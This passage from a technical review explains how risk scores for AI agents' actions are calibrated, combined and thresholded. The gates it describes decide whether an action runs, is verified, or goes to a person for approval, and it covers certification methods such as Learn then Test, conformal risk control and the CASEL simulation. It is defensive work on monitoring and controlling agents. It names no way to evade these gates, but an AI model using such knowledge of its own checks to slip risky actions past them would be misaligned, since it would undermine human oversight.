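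Different weights would not make the average calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. They also showed that the average lacks sharpness, meaning its values stay too close to the overall failure rate.

A short calculation shows why. Let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated forecasts, and let q = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, with w between 0 and 1. As before, Y is 1 if the action fails and 0 otherwise. Actions with a given p₁ fail at the rate p₁, so the mean of Y × p₁ equals the mean of p₁². The same is true for p₂, and it would have to be true for q if q were calibrated. But multiplying out the squares gives:

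mean of (Y × q) − mean of q² = w(1 − w) × mean of (p₁ − p₂)²

The right-hand side is the average variance of the two forecasts around q. It is positive whenever the forecasts sometimes differ, so q can't be calibrated, and greater disagreement between calibrated forecasts makes their average less calibrated. Since q has the right overall mean, the positive difference implies that the failure rate tends to be above q where q is high and below q where q is low.

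The mean of an ensemble can still be calibrated when its members are not, because the theorem assumes that each member is calibrated. Ensemble members are often overconfident, and averaging moves their extreme estimates toward the middle. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that averaging tends to widen forecasts, which helps explain why it works well when the individual ones are too narrow.

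In theory, the best approach is to pool the information behind the forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that this is often impossible, for example when a company keeps its data confidential. The next best is to estimate the failure rate given all the forecasts, Pr(Y = 1 | p₁, p₂). The last column of the table shows this rate, which is also what a trained formula is meant to estimate.

### Recalibrating after the merge

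A designer who wants to keep a simple average or sum can turn it into a failure probability by fitting an increasing function to the scores and known outcomes of past actions.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T. For a yes/no outcome, it divides the log-odds of the score q by T:

new log-odds = log(q/(1 − q)) / T

The developer tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest logarithmic loss on the calibration actions. A T above 1 moves every score toward 50 percent, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), which studies ways to combine several people's labels, applies temperature scaling after combining them, because one parameter is less likely to overfit a small calibration set and because the decisions stay the same. But no score can cross 50 percent, so no T can turn the 10 percent for two alarms into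 55 percent.

Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

new log-odds = a × log(q/(1 − q)) + b

This is a logistic regression with the merged score as its only input, and the developer fits it in the same way. If the merged score can fall outside 0 to 1, the developer uses the raw score instead of its log-odds. In the alarm example, the best fit is about 1.6 for a and 2.1 for b. It gives failure probabilities of about 20 percent for two alarms, 7.5 percent for one and 0.16 percent for none. The estimate for two alarms is still far too low, because the true log-odds don't lie on a straight line and the fit depends mostly on the much larger groups with one alarm or none.

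Isotonic regression assumes only that the failure rate never falls as the score rises:

1. The developer sorts the calibration actions by score and calculates the failure rate at each score.
2. If the failure rate at one score is lower than at the score before it, the developer merges the two groups and gives both their joint failure rate.
3. The developer repeats this until the rates never fall.

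Suppose there are four risk scores, from lowest to highest, with 50 actions each, and 1, 6, 4 and 15 of those actions failed. The failure rates are 2, 12, 8 and 30 percent. Isotonic regression doesn't let the failure probability fall as the score rises, so it merges the second and third groups and gives both 10 percent. With enough data, it would recover all three failure rates in the alarm example. With little data it can be dangerous, because if none of the 50 actions in the lowest group had failed, it would give that group a failure probability of zero.

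*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that applying a function that never decreases to a set of scores leaves their order unchanged except for ties. Any threshold on the new score therefore corresponds to some threshold on the old one. Recalibrating the merged score with such a function doesn't improve the choice of 50 changes for review, but it does show which merged score corresponds to a failure probability of 20 percent.

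The developer should not recalibrate on scores from models trained on the same actions, because those scores look more accurate than they will be on new actions. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) avoids this problem in a system that diagnoses a heart-valve defect from ultrasound. The researchers split the training cases into three parts and score each part with combining models trained on the other two, so no case is scored by a combining model that trained on it. They then fit Platt scaling to these scores and use the results to choose the decision threshold. They don't use the final test cases in any of these steps.

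### Before or after combining

Even if each signal is calibrated before averaging, the average still needs to be recalibrated. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, tested this with ensembles of neural networks. Even with the best temperature for each member, the averaged prediction was less confident than it should have been, as the theorem implies. The best temperature for the average was consistently lower than the best temperatures for the members. Rahaman and Thiéry (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, also found that the order of averaging and calibration matters, and recommended averaging before applying a temperature.

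Scaling the estimates before averaging them can also change which action looks riskier. Suppose two ensemble members give action X failure probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01, and both give action Y 0.25. The means are 0.255 and 0.25, so X ranks slightly higher. If the developer first applies a temperature of 2 to every estimate, the means become 0.296 for X and 0.366 for Y, so Y ranks higher. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that scaling first can likewise change the class an ensemble predicts. It still applies a shared temperature before averaging so that the researchers can check the individual members.

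Calibrating the inputs first is important when the formula treats them as probabilities. Suppose the developer adds log-odds, but the failure probability after an alarm from the second detector is actually 3 percent, not 10. That alarm should multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 11. The correct failure probability after both alarms is then about 25 percent, but the uncalibrated formula would give 55.

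A logistic regression on the log-odds of each signal doesn't need this first step. Platt scaling multiplies a signal's log-odds by one constant and adds another, and the regression's coefficients can do the same.

Better calibration of one signal also cannot replace the information in a second. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared pairs of language-model forecasters with single forecasters that were each Platt-scaled separately. In most of the 16 comparison groups, the best pair had a lower (better) Brier score than the best rescaled forecaster.

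### One score, two failure rates

Suppose a gate averages the failure probability p with one minus the confidence, and that p is exactly right. One kind of action has a p of 0.02 and a confidence of 0.82, and another has a p of 0.18 and a confidence of 0.98, so both get a merged score of 0.10. If the two kinds are equally common, 10 percent of the actions with this score fail. The score is therefore calibrated, even though none of these actions has a 10 percent chance of failing.

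Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the expected Brier score into three parts that separate these two kinds of error:

Brier score = calibration error + information lost in merging + remaining chance

The second part is the average squared difference between the failure rate at a given merged score and the failure rate given all the original inputs. In this example it is 0.08², or 0.0064. The first part, calibration error, is zero, and the remaining chance adds 0.0836, for a total of 0.09. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error, so it can't lower the total here. To reduce the second part, the gate has to use more information than the merged score contains.

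With the booking threshold of 20 percent, this error does no harm, because executing is the better choice for both kinds of action. If a failed change caused a loss of 15 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 13 percent. The gate would still execute everything, at an average loss of 1.5, while executing only the safer kind and holding the other would lower that to 1.15.

One remedy is to calibrate within groups, so that among actions in the same group g, a score of q means a failure rate of q:

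Pr(Y = 1 | q, g) = q

To recalibrate the merged score using disagreement between ensemble members, the developer divides the calibration actions into bands of low, medium and high variance and fits a separate function in each. A merged score of 0.10 might then become 0.04 in the low band and 0.16 in the high band. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this can change how actions from different bands rank against each other.

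The groups have to separate actions with different failure rates. In the example with rates of 2 and 18 percent, grouping by bands of p would solve the problem, but grouping by bands of variance would help only if variance differed between the two kinds of action. The type of action may be a better basis for the groups, since deleting a table and changing a date can get the same score and fail for unrelated reasons.

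Each additional group also leaves less data for the others. With 10,000 logged actions, three bands and ten score ranges make 30 cells of about 333 actions each. If 1 percent of actions fail, a typical cell has three or four failures, and the standard error of its failure rate is about 0.55 percentage points, more than half the rate itself. A simpler version of Platt scaling uses the same a for every band and a separate b for each. It needs four parameters for three bands, but it assumes that disagreement multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor at every score.

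### An upper limit in place of the score

Liu and colleagues, who designed the gate for wireless networks, deal with sparse data by replacing each score with a cautious upper limit. They calculate this limit from the output of their fitted logistic model after Platt scaling, not from their hand-weighted sum, which remains a separate condition in the version of the gate that uses it.

They sort actions from a separate set of simulated runs by risk class and score range. In each cell they count the unsafe actions and calculate a one-sided 95 percent Clopper–Pearson limit. This is the unsafe rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have only a 5 percent chance. With no unsafe actions among n, the limit solves:

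(1 − limit)ⁿ = 0.05

If a cell has no failures, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is 5.8 percent after 50 actions and 0.6 percent after 500. A cell with few observations therefore gets a high limit even if none of its actions failed.

Liu and colleagues then make the limits monotone by giving each score range the highest limit found in that range or any lower one, and call the result an envelope. If the cell with 50 actions has the lower scores, the cell with 500 actions also gets a limit of 5.8 percent. The gate lets an action through only if its envelope value is within the budget for its risk class, which by default is 20 percent for low-risk actions, 10 percent for medium-risk and 5 percent for high-risk. A high-risk action can pass only if its cell has at least 59 observations, even if none of them failed. In one of their fits, the envelope excluded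 the high-risk class altogether.

An envelope value is, by design, too high to be a calibrated probability. Summing the values over many actions would overstate the expected number of failures, and multiplying them by losses would make the gate hold more actions than Chow's rule would. The budgets also work more like tuned settings than tolerated failure rates. In the energy-saving comparison, Liu and colleagues selected budgets of 60, 30 and 15 percent, three times the default. With these budgets, the gate allowed an unsafe action at only about 1 percent of all decision points.

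They checked the envelope on further simulated runs. The unsafe rate exceeded the limit in only one cell, which was the same before and after the gate fetched extra evidence. In that cell, 16 of 100 actions were unsafe, compared with a limit of 13.16 percent. If the true rate were at the limit, a gap at least this large would occur about 24 percent of the time, so the check gives no strong reason to doubt the envelope. However, with only 100 actions, the check could easily miss a limit that was somewhat too low.

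The 95 percent confidence applies to each limit separately, so with many cells some limits will probably be too low. The calculation also assumes that the actions in a cell are independent and have the same chance of being unsafe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that decisions within one run may be related. The assumption of equal chances failed in the example with rates of 2 and 18 percent, although sorting by risk class makes it more plausible.

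### Calibrated inputs to a robot's score

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, calibrate the risk estimates before merging them. Their system predicts how each of several candidate movements would turn out and ranks the movements by a single cost:

cost = −λₚ × progress + λ_c × P(collision) + λₛ × P(stuck) + λ_f × P(failure) + λᵤ × u + λ_m × control cost

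The λs are weights chosen on validation data. The uncertainty u is the variance of an ensemble's risk estimates plus a multiple of the disagreement about the predicted future state. The control cost penalizes jerky or wasteful movements. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest cost among those that pass fixed checks on limits such as joint range and stopping distance.

To make the risk estimates reliable, the framework applies temperature scaling to each risk, uses u to lower the rank of movements that the model can't predict well, and adds a conformal wrapper, which uses past cases to set the collision threshold for a chosen error rate.

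Zhong and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the collision estimates from 0.072 to 0.052, and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079, on 1,000 simulated examples from one training run. In a separate comparison over three runs, a term in the training loss that rewards calibration lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.04, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.88.

Better calibration made little difference to the robot's behavior. In the simulator, the full system completed 62 percent of 600 tasks and collided in 3 percent. Removing the calibration term from training lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points, which is within the noise for a test of this size. The small effect is unsurprising because the robot uses the merged cost only to choose among candidate movements. The cost is not a probability even when every risk in it is calibrated, and it can be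 negative if a movement is expected to make enough progress.

The simulated system also used u and the conformal wrapper, but Zhong and colleagues report no error rate for the wrapper and no test of the ranking without u. They planned to check whether u predicts the model's errors but give no result, and they did not test the system on a real robot. A designer who wanted to hold back every movement whose cost exceeds a threshold would have to recalibrate the cost itself against recorded failures.

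## Where the threshold can be set and what it guarantees

A designer can base a gate's threshold on the losses, on a limit on selective risk, or on the number of actions that reviewers can handle. The three methods need different information and achieve different things:

| Basis for the threshold | What the designer needs to know | What the threshold achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | the losses from a failure and from a hold, and a calibrated failure probability | the lowest expected loss |
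| Limit on selective risk | the highest acceptable failure rate, and the outcomes of fresh actions | a bound on the failure rate among executed actions |
| Review capacity | the number of reviews available, and recent scores | a steady workload, but no bound on failures |

### Losses, risk limits and review capacity

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.2 in the booking example. *Act or Escalate* (2026) derives the same rule for language-model agents and proves that a constant error in the probabilities raises the expected loss, and that a larger error raises it more. If the estimates are 5 percentage points too low, the gate executes actions with a true failure probability of up to 0.25, and the worst of them have an expected loss of 2.5 instead of 2. If the estimates are 10 points too low, the worst have an expected loss of 3, so the excess doubles from 0.5 to 1. The gate also wrongly executes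 about twice as many actions, which makes the total extra loss roughly four times as large.

Designers who can't state the losses often choose a threshold by hand. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing, and acknowledges that finding a good threshold for a new setting may take some trial and tuning.

A limit on selective risk applies to the average over all executed actions, so it can allow individual actions that a threshold based on losses would hold. Suppose 900 booking changes each have a 1 percent chance of failing and 100 each have a 40 percent chance. If the gate executes them all, 4.9 percent fail on average, which is within a limit of 5 percent. But executing each of the 100 risky changes has an expected loss of 4, while holding it would lose 2.

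The average can also hide a rare but dangerous type of action. If 1 percent of an agent's actions set a bank account number, every one of them could be wrong without exceeding an overall limit of 1 percent. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each type of field in a tool call, and pools the types too rare to calibrate alone.

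Setting a threshold from review capacity requires no data on outcomes. If staff can review 50 of 1,000 changes a day, the threshold is the score that 5 percent of recent changes exceed. If the number of changes doubles, the threshold has to rise until only 2.5 percent exceed it, even though the changes that no longer get reviewed are no safer than before. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem because their wireless gate had a quota on the evidence it could fetch. They chose thresholds offline for different points in the daily load cycle and interpolated between them. On average, this produced more timely, valid network changes than a single threshold.

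Some scores take too few distinct values for a threshold to match a capacity exactly. The gate in *POLAR* (2026) approved 979 plans by tool-using agents, and the plans' scores took only four values: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 would exclude none of these plans, but raising it any further would exclude at least 10.7 percent of them.

If the failure probabilities are calibrated, the firm can also use a capacity threshold to check whether it has the right amount of review capacity. Suppose a failure costs 10, and a review costs 2 and prevents the failure. If the safest change under review has a failure probability of 0.35, the firm should pay for more reviews, because executing a slightly safer change without review loses almost 3.5 on average. If that probability is 0.05, some reviews cost more than they save.

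### Certifying a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the rental firm accepts a failure rate of at most 5 percent among executed changes and wants to be 95 percent confident of meeting that limit. The procedure works as follows:

1. The developer fixes the score, including all its weights and any recalibration.
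2. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds, here 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.
3. The developer collects fresh actions from the same source that the gate will face. For each threshold, the developer counts the actions it would let through and how many of them failed. The sample includes only one action per task, because errors within a task are correlated, as Lin and colleagues found.
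4. For each threshold, the developer calculates an upper confidence limit on the failure rate.
5. The developer keeps the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is at most 5 percent. If none qualifies, the gate executes nothing.

With five thresholds, the developer divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error by five (the Bonferroni correction) and calculates each upper limit at 99 percent confidence. The chance that any of the five limits is too low is then at most 5 percent.

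For yes/no failures, the developer can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses in its version of the procedure, gives a simpler one:

upper limit = observed failure rate + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

Here K is the number of thresholds, δ is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of actions that the threshold lets through. With 2,000 fresh actions, the results might look like this:

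| Threshold | Actions let through | Failures | Observed rate | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 24 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 45 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 0.15 | 1,700 | 68 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| 0.20 | 1,800 | 86 | 4.8% | 6.1% | 8.4% |

A developer who looked only at the observed rates would choose a threshold of 0.20. The exact limits allow 0.10, with 75 percent coverage, and Hoeffding's inequality allows none of the five thresholds.

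*Learn then Test* also includes a less conservative correction called fixed-sequence testing. The developer tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to most permissive, and stops at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full 5 percent. The threshold of 0.15 now passes because its exact limit falls to 4.9 percent, and coverage rises to 85 percent. The threshold of 0.20 still fails, with a limit of 5.7 percent. The order matters because if the strictest threshold lets through only 50 actions, it fails even with no bad outcomes, and the procedure stops there.

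The usual normal approximation is unsafe for rare failures because it estimates the margin from the observed failure rate. After ten actions without a failure, it gives an upper limit of zero. *SIFT* (2026) uses the binomial limit with the same correction for several thresholds, and notes that a normal approximation would make the guarantee only asymptotic, so it would hold only for very large samples.

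The procedure certifies that the selective risk at the chosen threshold is at most 5 percent. If a developer repeated the whole procedure many times, this claim would be false at most 5 percent of the time. The score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. A poor score still gives a valid guarantee, but coverage will be lower.

The outcomes must cover every action the candidate threshold would let through. If an earlier gate held everything that scored above 0.10, the firm can't use that gate's log to certify a threshold of 0.20, because nobody knows whether the actions that scored between 0.10 and 0.20 would have failed. The firm would have to run some of them in a simulator or have people judge them.

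### Separate data for tuning

The correction for five thresholds doesn't cover a developer who also tries many sets of weights on the same data. Suppose there are 100 sets of weights, each lets through 59 actions, and each has a true failure rate of 6 percent. A set passes a single test of the 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence if none of its 59 actions fails, which happens 2.6 percent of the time. If the results were independent, at least one of the 100 sets would pass about 93 percent of the time, although none of them meets the limit. In practice, different weights let through many of the same actions, which lowers that chance by an unknown amount.

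The developer can avoid the problem by choosing the weights and a single threshold on one dataset, then testing that choice once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a search on the calibration data. The paper's system accepts a language model's answer to a mathematics problem if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified enough of the evidence for it. The acceptance rule has three cutoffs, with 125 possible combinations, and at most 15 percent of accepted answers may be wrong.

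When the experiment was repeated on 20 random splits of the data, searching all 125 combinations on the calibration data certified a rule in none of them, while choosing one combination on separate data certified it in 12. The search failed because the calibration sample was too small. With 125 combinations, each test is allowed only a 0.04 percent chance of wrongly certifying a rule, so even a rule with no errors needs 49 accepted answers. The system found a proof for an answer to only about 28 percent of the 151 calibration problems, or about 42. A single test needs only 19 accepted answers without an error.

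With a better program for translating the problems into Lean, the full search certified a rule in 17 of the 20 splits. More usable evidence therefore helped more than a better statistical procedure. The model's most frequent answer was already right 91 percent of the time, which kept errors well within the 15 percent limit, and Bourigault and colleagues present the certificate, not the accuracy, as their contribution.

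*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same type of guarantee to a language model that judges other models' outputs, using human labels to set the threshold. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it flags the case for a person.

Holding out separate data helps little if there are too few cases. *NEXUS* (2026) used validation data to choose thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10 for an agent's gate, and found that its default thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70 gave almost identical results on the test data. The paper takes this as a sign that no information leaked from the test data, but the test set had only about 64 cases. The difference in accuracy amounts to about one case, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good threshold from a mediocre one.

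### Guarantees that hold only on average

*Learn then Test* limits the chance that the chosen threshold is too risky. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that limits only the average risk over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Suppose this method produces a threshold with a 1 percent risk nine times out of ten and one with a 41 percent risk the tenth time. The average risk is 5 percent, so the method meets a 5 percent limit, even though one developer in ten would end up with a dangerous gate.

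The method keeps the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(total loss on the calibration actions + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of calibration actions and B is the largest possible loss on one action. Adding B treats the next action as if it were the worst possible. With 999 calibration actions, a loss of 1 per failure and a limit of 5 percent, the threshold can let through at most 49 failures.

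The proof behind conformal risk control requires that the loss never falls when the gate becomes more permissive. Without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The number of executed failures per proposed action meets the condition, but selective risk (the share of executed actions that fail) does not, because it falls whenever the gate executes one more action that succeeds. Conformal risk control can therefore limit a gate to 5 failures per 100 proposed actions, but if the gate executes only 20 of them, a quarter of the executed actions could still fail.

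*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that uses conformal prediction, a special case of this method. A language model scores several candidate actions, and the planner keeps the set of candidates that score above a threshold calibrated on example instructions. This set contains the correct action with a probability that the user chooses. The robot acts if only one candidate remains and asks for help otherwise. If the chosen probability is 95 percent and the robot acts without help on a quarter of the instructions, up to 20 percent of those actions could be wrong.

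*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the average guarantee to selective risk. The error limit is looser when removing one calibration case moves the threshold further. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that the slack in selective risk is the slack in the average loss divided by the share of cases accepted. If the gate accepts a fifth of the cases, a slack of 1 percentage point in the average loss becomes 5 points in selective risk.

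They also found an error in an earlier method that takes the most permissive threshold meeting a slightly tightened limit on the calibration data. In an artificial problem with 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20 percent, that method has a true average error rate of 20.8 percent, so its guarantee doesn't hold.

Wang and colleagues' method first certifies a safe threshold on separate data, then allows a limited number of steps beyond it. On one set of common-sense questions, it let a language model give 77.5 percent of its answers, compared with 67.3 percent at the safe threshold. The model's error rate on all the questions was about 16 percent, so giving every answer would have met the 20 percent error limit. *Learn then Test* accepted more answers than Wang and colleagues' method in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its guarantee applies to the threshold in use. It therefore seems the better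 default for a gate.

### The price of rare failures

Lonkar calculated that certifying a failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 actions without a failure by the exact method. Hoeffding's inequality takes about 1.5 million actions without a failure, because √(ln(20)/(2n)) must be at most 0.001. It needs more actions because it allows for losses that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1, while a rare failure has a very small variance.

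Both figures count only actions that the gate lets through and assume a single threshold. With 20 candidate thresholds and the Bonferroni correction, the exact method needs about 6,000 failure-free actions. Looser error limits require far fewer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates that with ten candidate thresholds and 90 percent confidence, certification takes at least 44 accepted answers for an error limit of 10 percent, 29 for 15 percent, 21 for 20 percent and 13 for 30 percent.

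These are minimum sizes, and a gate that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in 2,995 actions is only 22 percent. After one failure, the developer would need about 4,740 actions in total. The plan has to allow for this before testing starts, because continuing until the test passes would invalidate the confidence level.

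When losses vary in size, a developer can replace Hoeffding's inequality with the sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which *Learn then Test* uses for any loss between 0 and 1. If the observed loss is zero, this bound requires the same 2,995 actions as the exact method.

### CASEL

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested thresholds based on losses, risk limits and capacity in one simulation. CASEL is a gate for agents that use software tools. It multiplies the failure probability p by a consequence c between 0 and 1, which estimates how bad a failure would be. It then chooses the response with the lowest value of:

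remaining share of failures × p × c + λ × computation + μ × human effort

Zhang and colleagues assumed that verifying an action leaves 42 percent of its failures, that trying it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) leaves 15 percent, and that asking a person to approve it leaves 4 percent. The sandbox is available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible ones with serious consequences. The full design also includes abstaining and asking the user to clarify, but the main comparison uses neither.

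In the main comparison, λ was about 0.012 and μ about 0.009. Suppose a search and an irreversible payment both have a failure probability of 0.10. If the search has a consequence of 0.05, executing it scores 0.005 and verifying it scores about 0.014, so the gate executes it. If the payment has a consequence of 0.9, executing it scores 0.09, verifying it about 0.05 and getting approval about 0.035, so the gate sends it to a person for approval.

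The simulation ran 20 times, each with 6,000 test tasks of 20 actions. In the table, a harmful task has at least one failed action with a consequence of 0.45 or more, and average harm is the sum of the consequences of all failures in a task, averaged over tasks. Zhang and colleagues set every gate to use the same amount of extra computation. They did this using only the scores, as a designer with a fixed review capacity would.

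| Gate | Harmful tasks | Average harm | Actions sent for approval | Tasks without a failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability only | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Consequence only | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Product p × c | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% | 47.0% |
| CASEL, uncalibrated | 8.22% | 0.129 | 8.4% | 47.8% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 0% | 46.6% |
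| CASEL with a budget per task | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% | 45.8% |

Without any gate, 32.76 percent of tasks were harmful. Ranking actions by failure probability alone, which Zhang and colleagues call an uncertainty gate, left about twice as many harmful tasks as CASEL. The simple product led to slightly fewer harmful tasks and slightly less average harm than CASEL, but it sent 45 percent more actions to a person, so CASEL's more elaborate rule mainly saved reviewers' time. When they matched the gates on human effort as well as computation, the product still had fewer harmful tasks than CASEL, 6.22 percent, but slightly more average harm, 0.126.

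Calibration reduced the failure probability's ECE by 94.5 percent and its Brier score by 9.3 percent, but it lowered the share of harmful tasks by only 1.2 percentage points. Equipping CASEL with responses suited to reversible and irreversible actions made a much bigger difference, as the verification-only row shows.

All these results depend on how effective the responses are assumed to be. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every response, CASEL's share of harmful tasks rose to 21.0 percent, compared with 24.3 percent for the uncertainty gate. CASEL still did better, but most of its advantage disappeared. The simulated consequences also ranged widely, from about 0.02 for many searches to 1 for some irreversible actions, which favors gates that take consequences into account.

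To test a certified threshold, the researchers took one random action from each of 40,000 fresh tasks and applied Hoeffding's inequality to 20 candidate thresholds on p × c, with 90 percent confidence. The limit applied to the average consequence-weighted loss among the actions the gate executed directly. They measured this loss for the complete gate because a certificate for all actions below a threshold doesn't cover a riskier subset the gate might select.

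With a limit of 0.015 or more, CASEL passed without an added threshold, with 69.1 percent coverage and a true risk of 0.0048. With a limit of 0.014, the procedure chose a threshold that reduced coverage to 62.3 percent and the true risk to 0.0035. Below 0.014, no threshold passed. The true risk never exceeded the limit and was less than a third of it in both of these cases.

The gap comes from the inequality. At 62.3 percent coverage, about 24,900 of the 40,000 actions count, and the margin is √(ln(200)/49,800), or about 0.0103. Adding this to the risk of 0.0035 gives about 0.014. The sharper bound from *Learn then Test* would give an upper limit of about 0.005 on the same data. Using 160,000 actions instead of 40,000 halved the margin, and the lowest limit that passed in every run fell to 0.009.

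The per-task budget was meant to limit the total harm from actions that CASEL executes without a check. The gate adds up p × c for these actions and stops executing directly once the next one would take the total above 0.08. At equal computation, the budget raised the share of harmful tasks from 7.02 to 11.82 percent. Once a task has used up its budget, the gate has to check even harmless actions. Keeping computation equal despite these checks meant raising λ to 0.02, so before the budget ran out, the gate verified an action only if p × c exceeded about 0.034 instead of 0.02.

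The budget did not reliably limit harm either. The proof requires each amount deducted from the budget to be at least the action's true expected harm, but calibrated estimates are sometimes too low. Here they were too low for 54 percent of the directly executed actions. Actual harm from those actions exceeded the budget by 2 percent on average, and by 10 percent when the budget was 0.04. The budget also excluded failures that remained after a check, which caused about half of all harm.

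## How the score holds up over long tasks and in changing conditions

A gate checks one action at a time, but a task can take dozens of actions. Suppose each of 50 actions has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. If the actions always fail together, the chance is only 1 percent, and if no two of them ever fail in the same task, it is 50 percent. Even perfectly calibrated scores for the individual actions therefore don't determine the chance of a failure during the task.

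The expected number of failures is 0.5 in every case, because expected values add up however the failures are related. CASEL relied on this when it added up expected harm for its budget per task. But the chance that a task finishes without a failure also depends on how the failures are related.

### From single steps to the whole task

Disagreement between ensemble members can help predict failures over a long task, even if it doesn't improve the prediction of a single failure. If the agent makes the same booking change 50 times in one task, the chance that all 50 writes succeed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, for action A, whose writes fail independently. For action B it is 90 percent, because the writes all succeed or all fail together.

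Lin and colleagues show that calibrated step scores don't determine the chance that a whole task succeeds. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their successes:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, the chance that both succeed is 81 percent if their outcomes are uncorrelated, 85.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 90 percent if it is 1.

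Multiplying the steps' success probabilities always gives the correct chance that the whole task succeeds if each probability is conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. This conditional probability can differ greatly from the step's overall success rate. Suppose a step fails 1 percent of the time overall, and its success has a correlation of 0.1 with the success of all earlier steps. If 99 percent of runs reach the step without a failure, it fails in about 0.9 percent of those runs. If only 60 percent do, it fails in about 0.2 percent of them, because most of the runs that were going to fail have already failed.

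These formulas assume that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that can retry. A developer could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed after it. The product would then be correct by definition, but nobody can observe this kind of success while the task is running.

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a limit of 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if, according to the simulator's planner, it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the steps, which assumes the steps are independent, predicted that 49.0 percent of runs would have no wrong step in the first 20 and 13.9 percent would have none in 50. The actual figures were 62.2 and 27.4 percent, so the assumption made the agent look less reliable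 than it was.

Overconfidence about single steps has the opposite effect, inflating the estimated chance of success, and can matter much more. In another experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers, but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains when Lin and colleagues multiplied the confidences. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence about single answers contributed 0.468 to the overestimate of success, while the correlation changed the result by only 0.048. A developer should therefore correct the step scores before addressing how they combine.

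### Stated confidence late in a task

An agent can also estimate the success of the whole task directly. Lin and colleagues had four models do this at every step. Two answered questions by searching for passages, with a limit of six steps, and two did the household chores. The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The last column lists whether the stated chance or a logistic regression using only the step number was better at ranking successful runs above failed ones.

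| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −0.10 | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +0.25 | +0.61 | stated chance |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | −0.12 | +0.42 | step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | +0.30 | +0.83 | step number |

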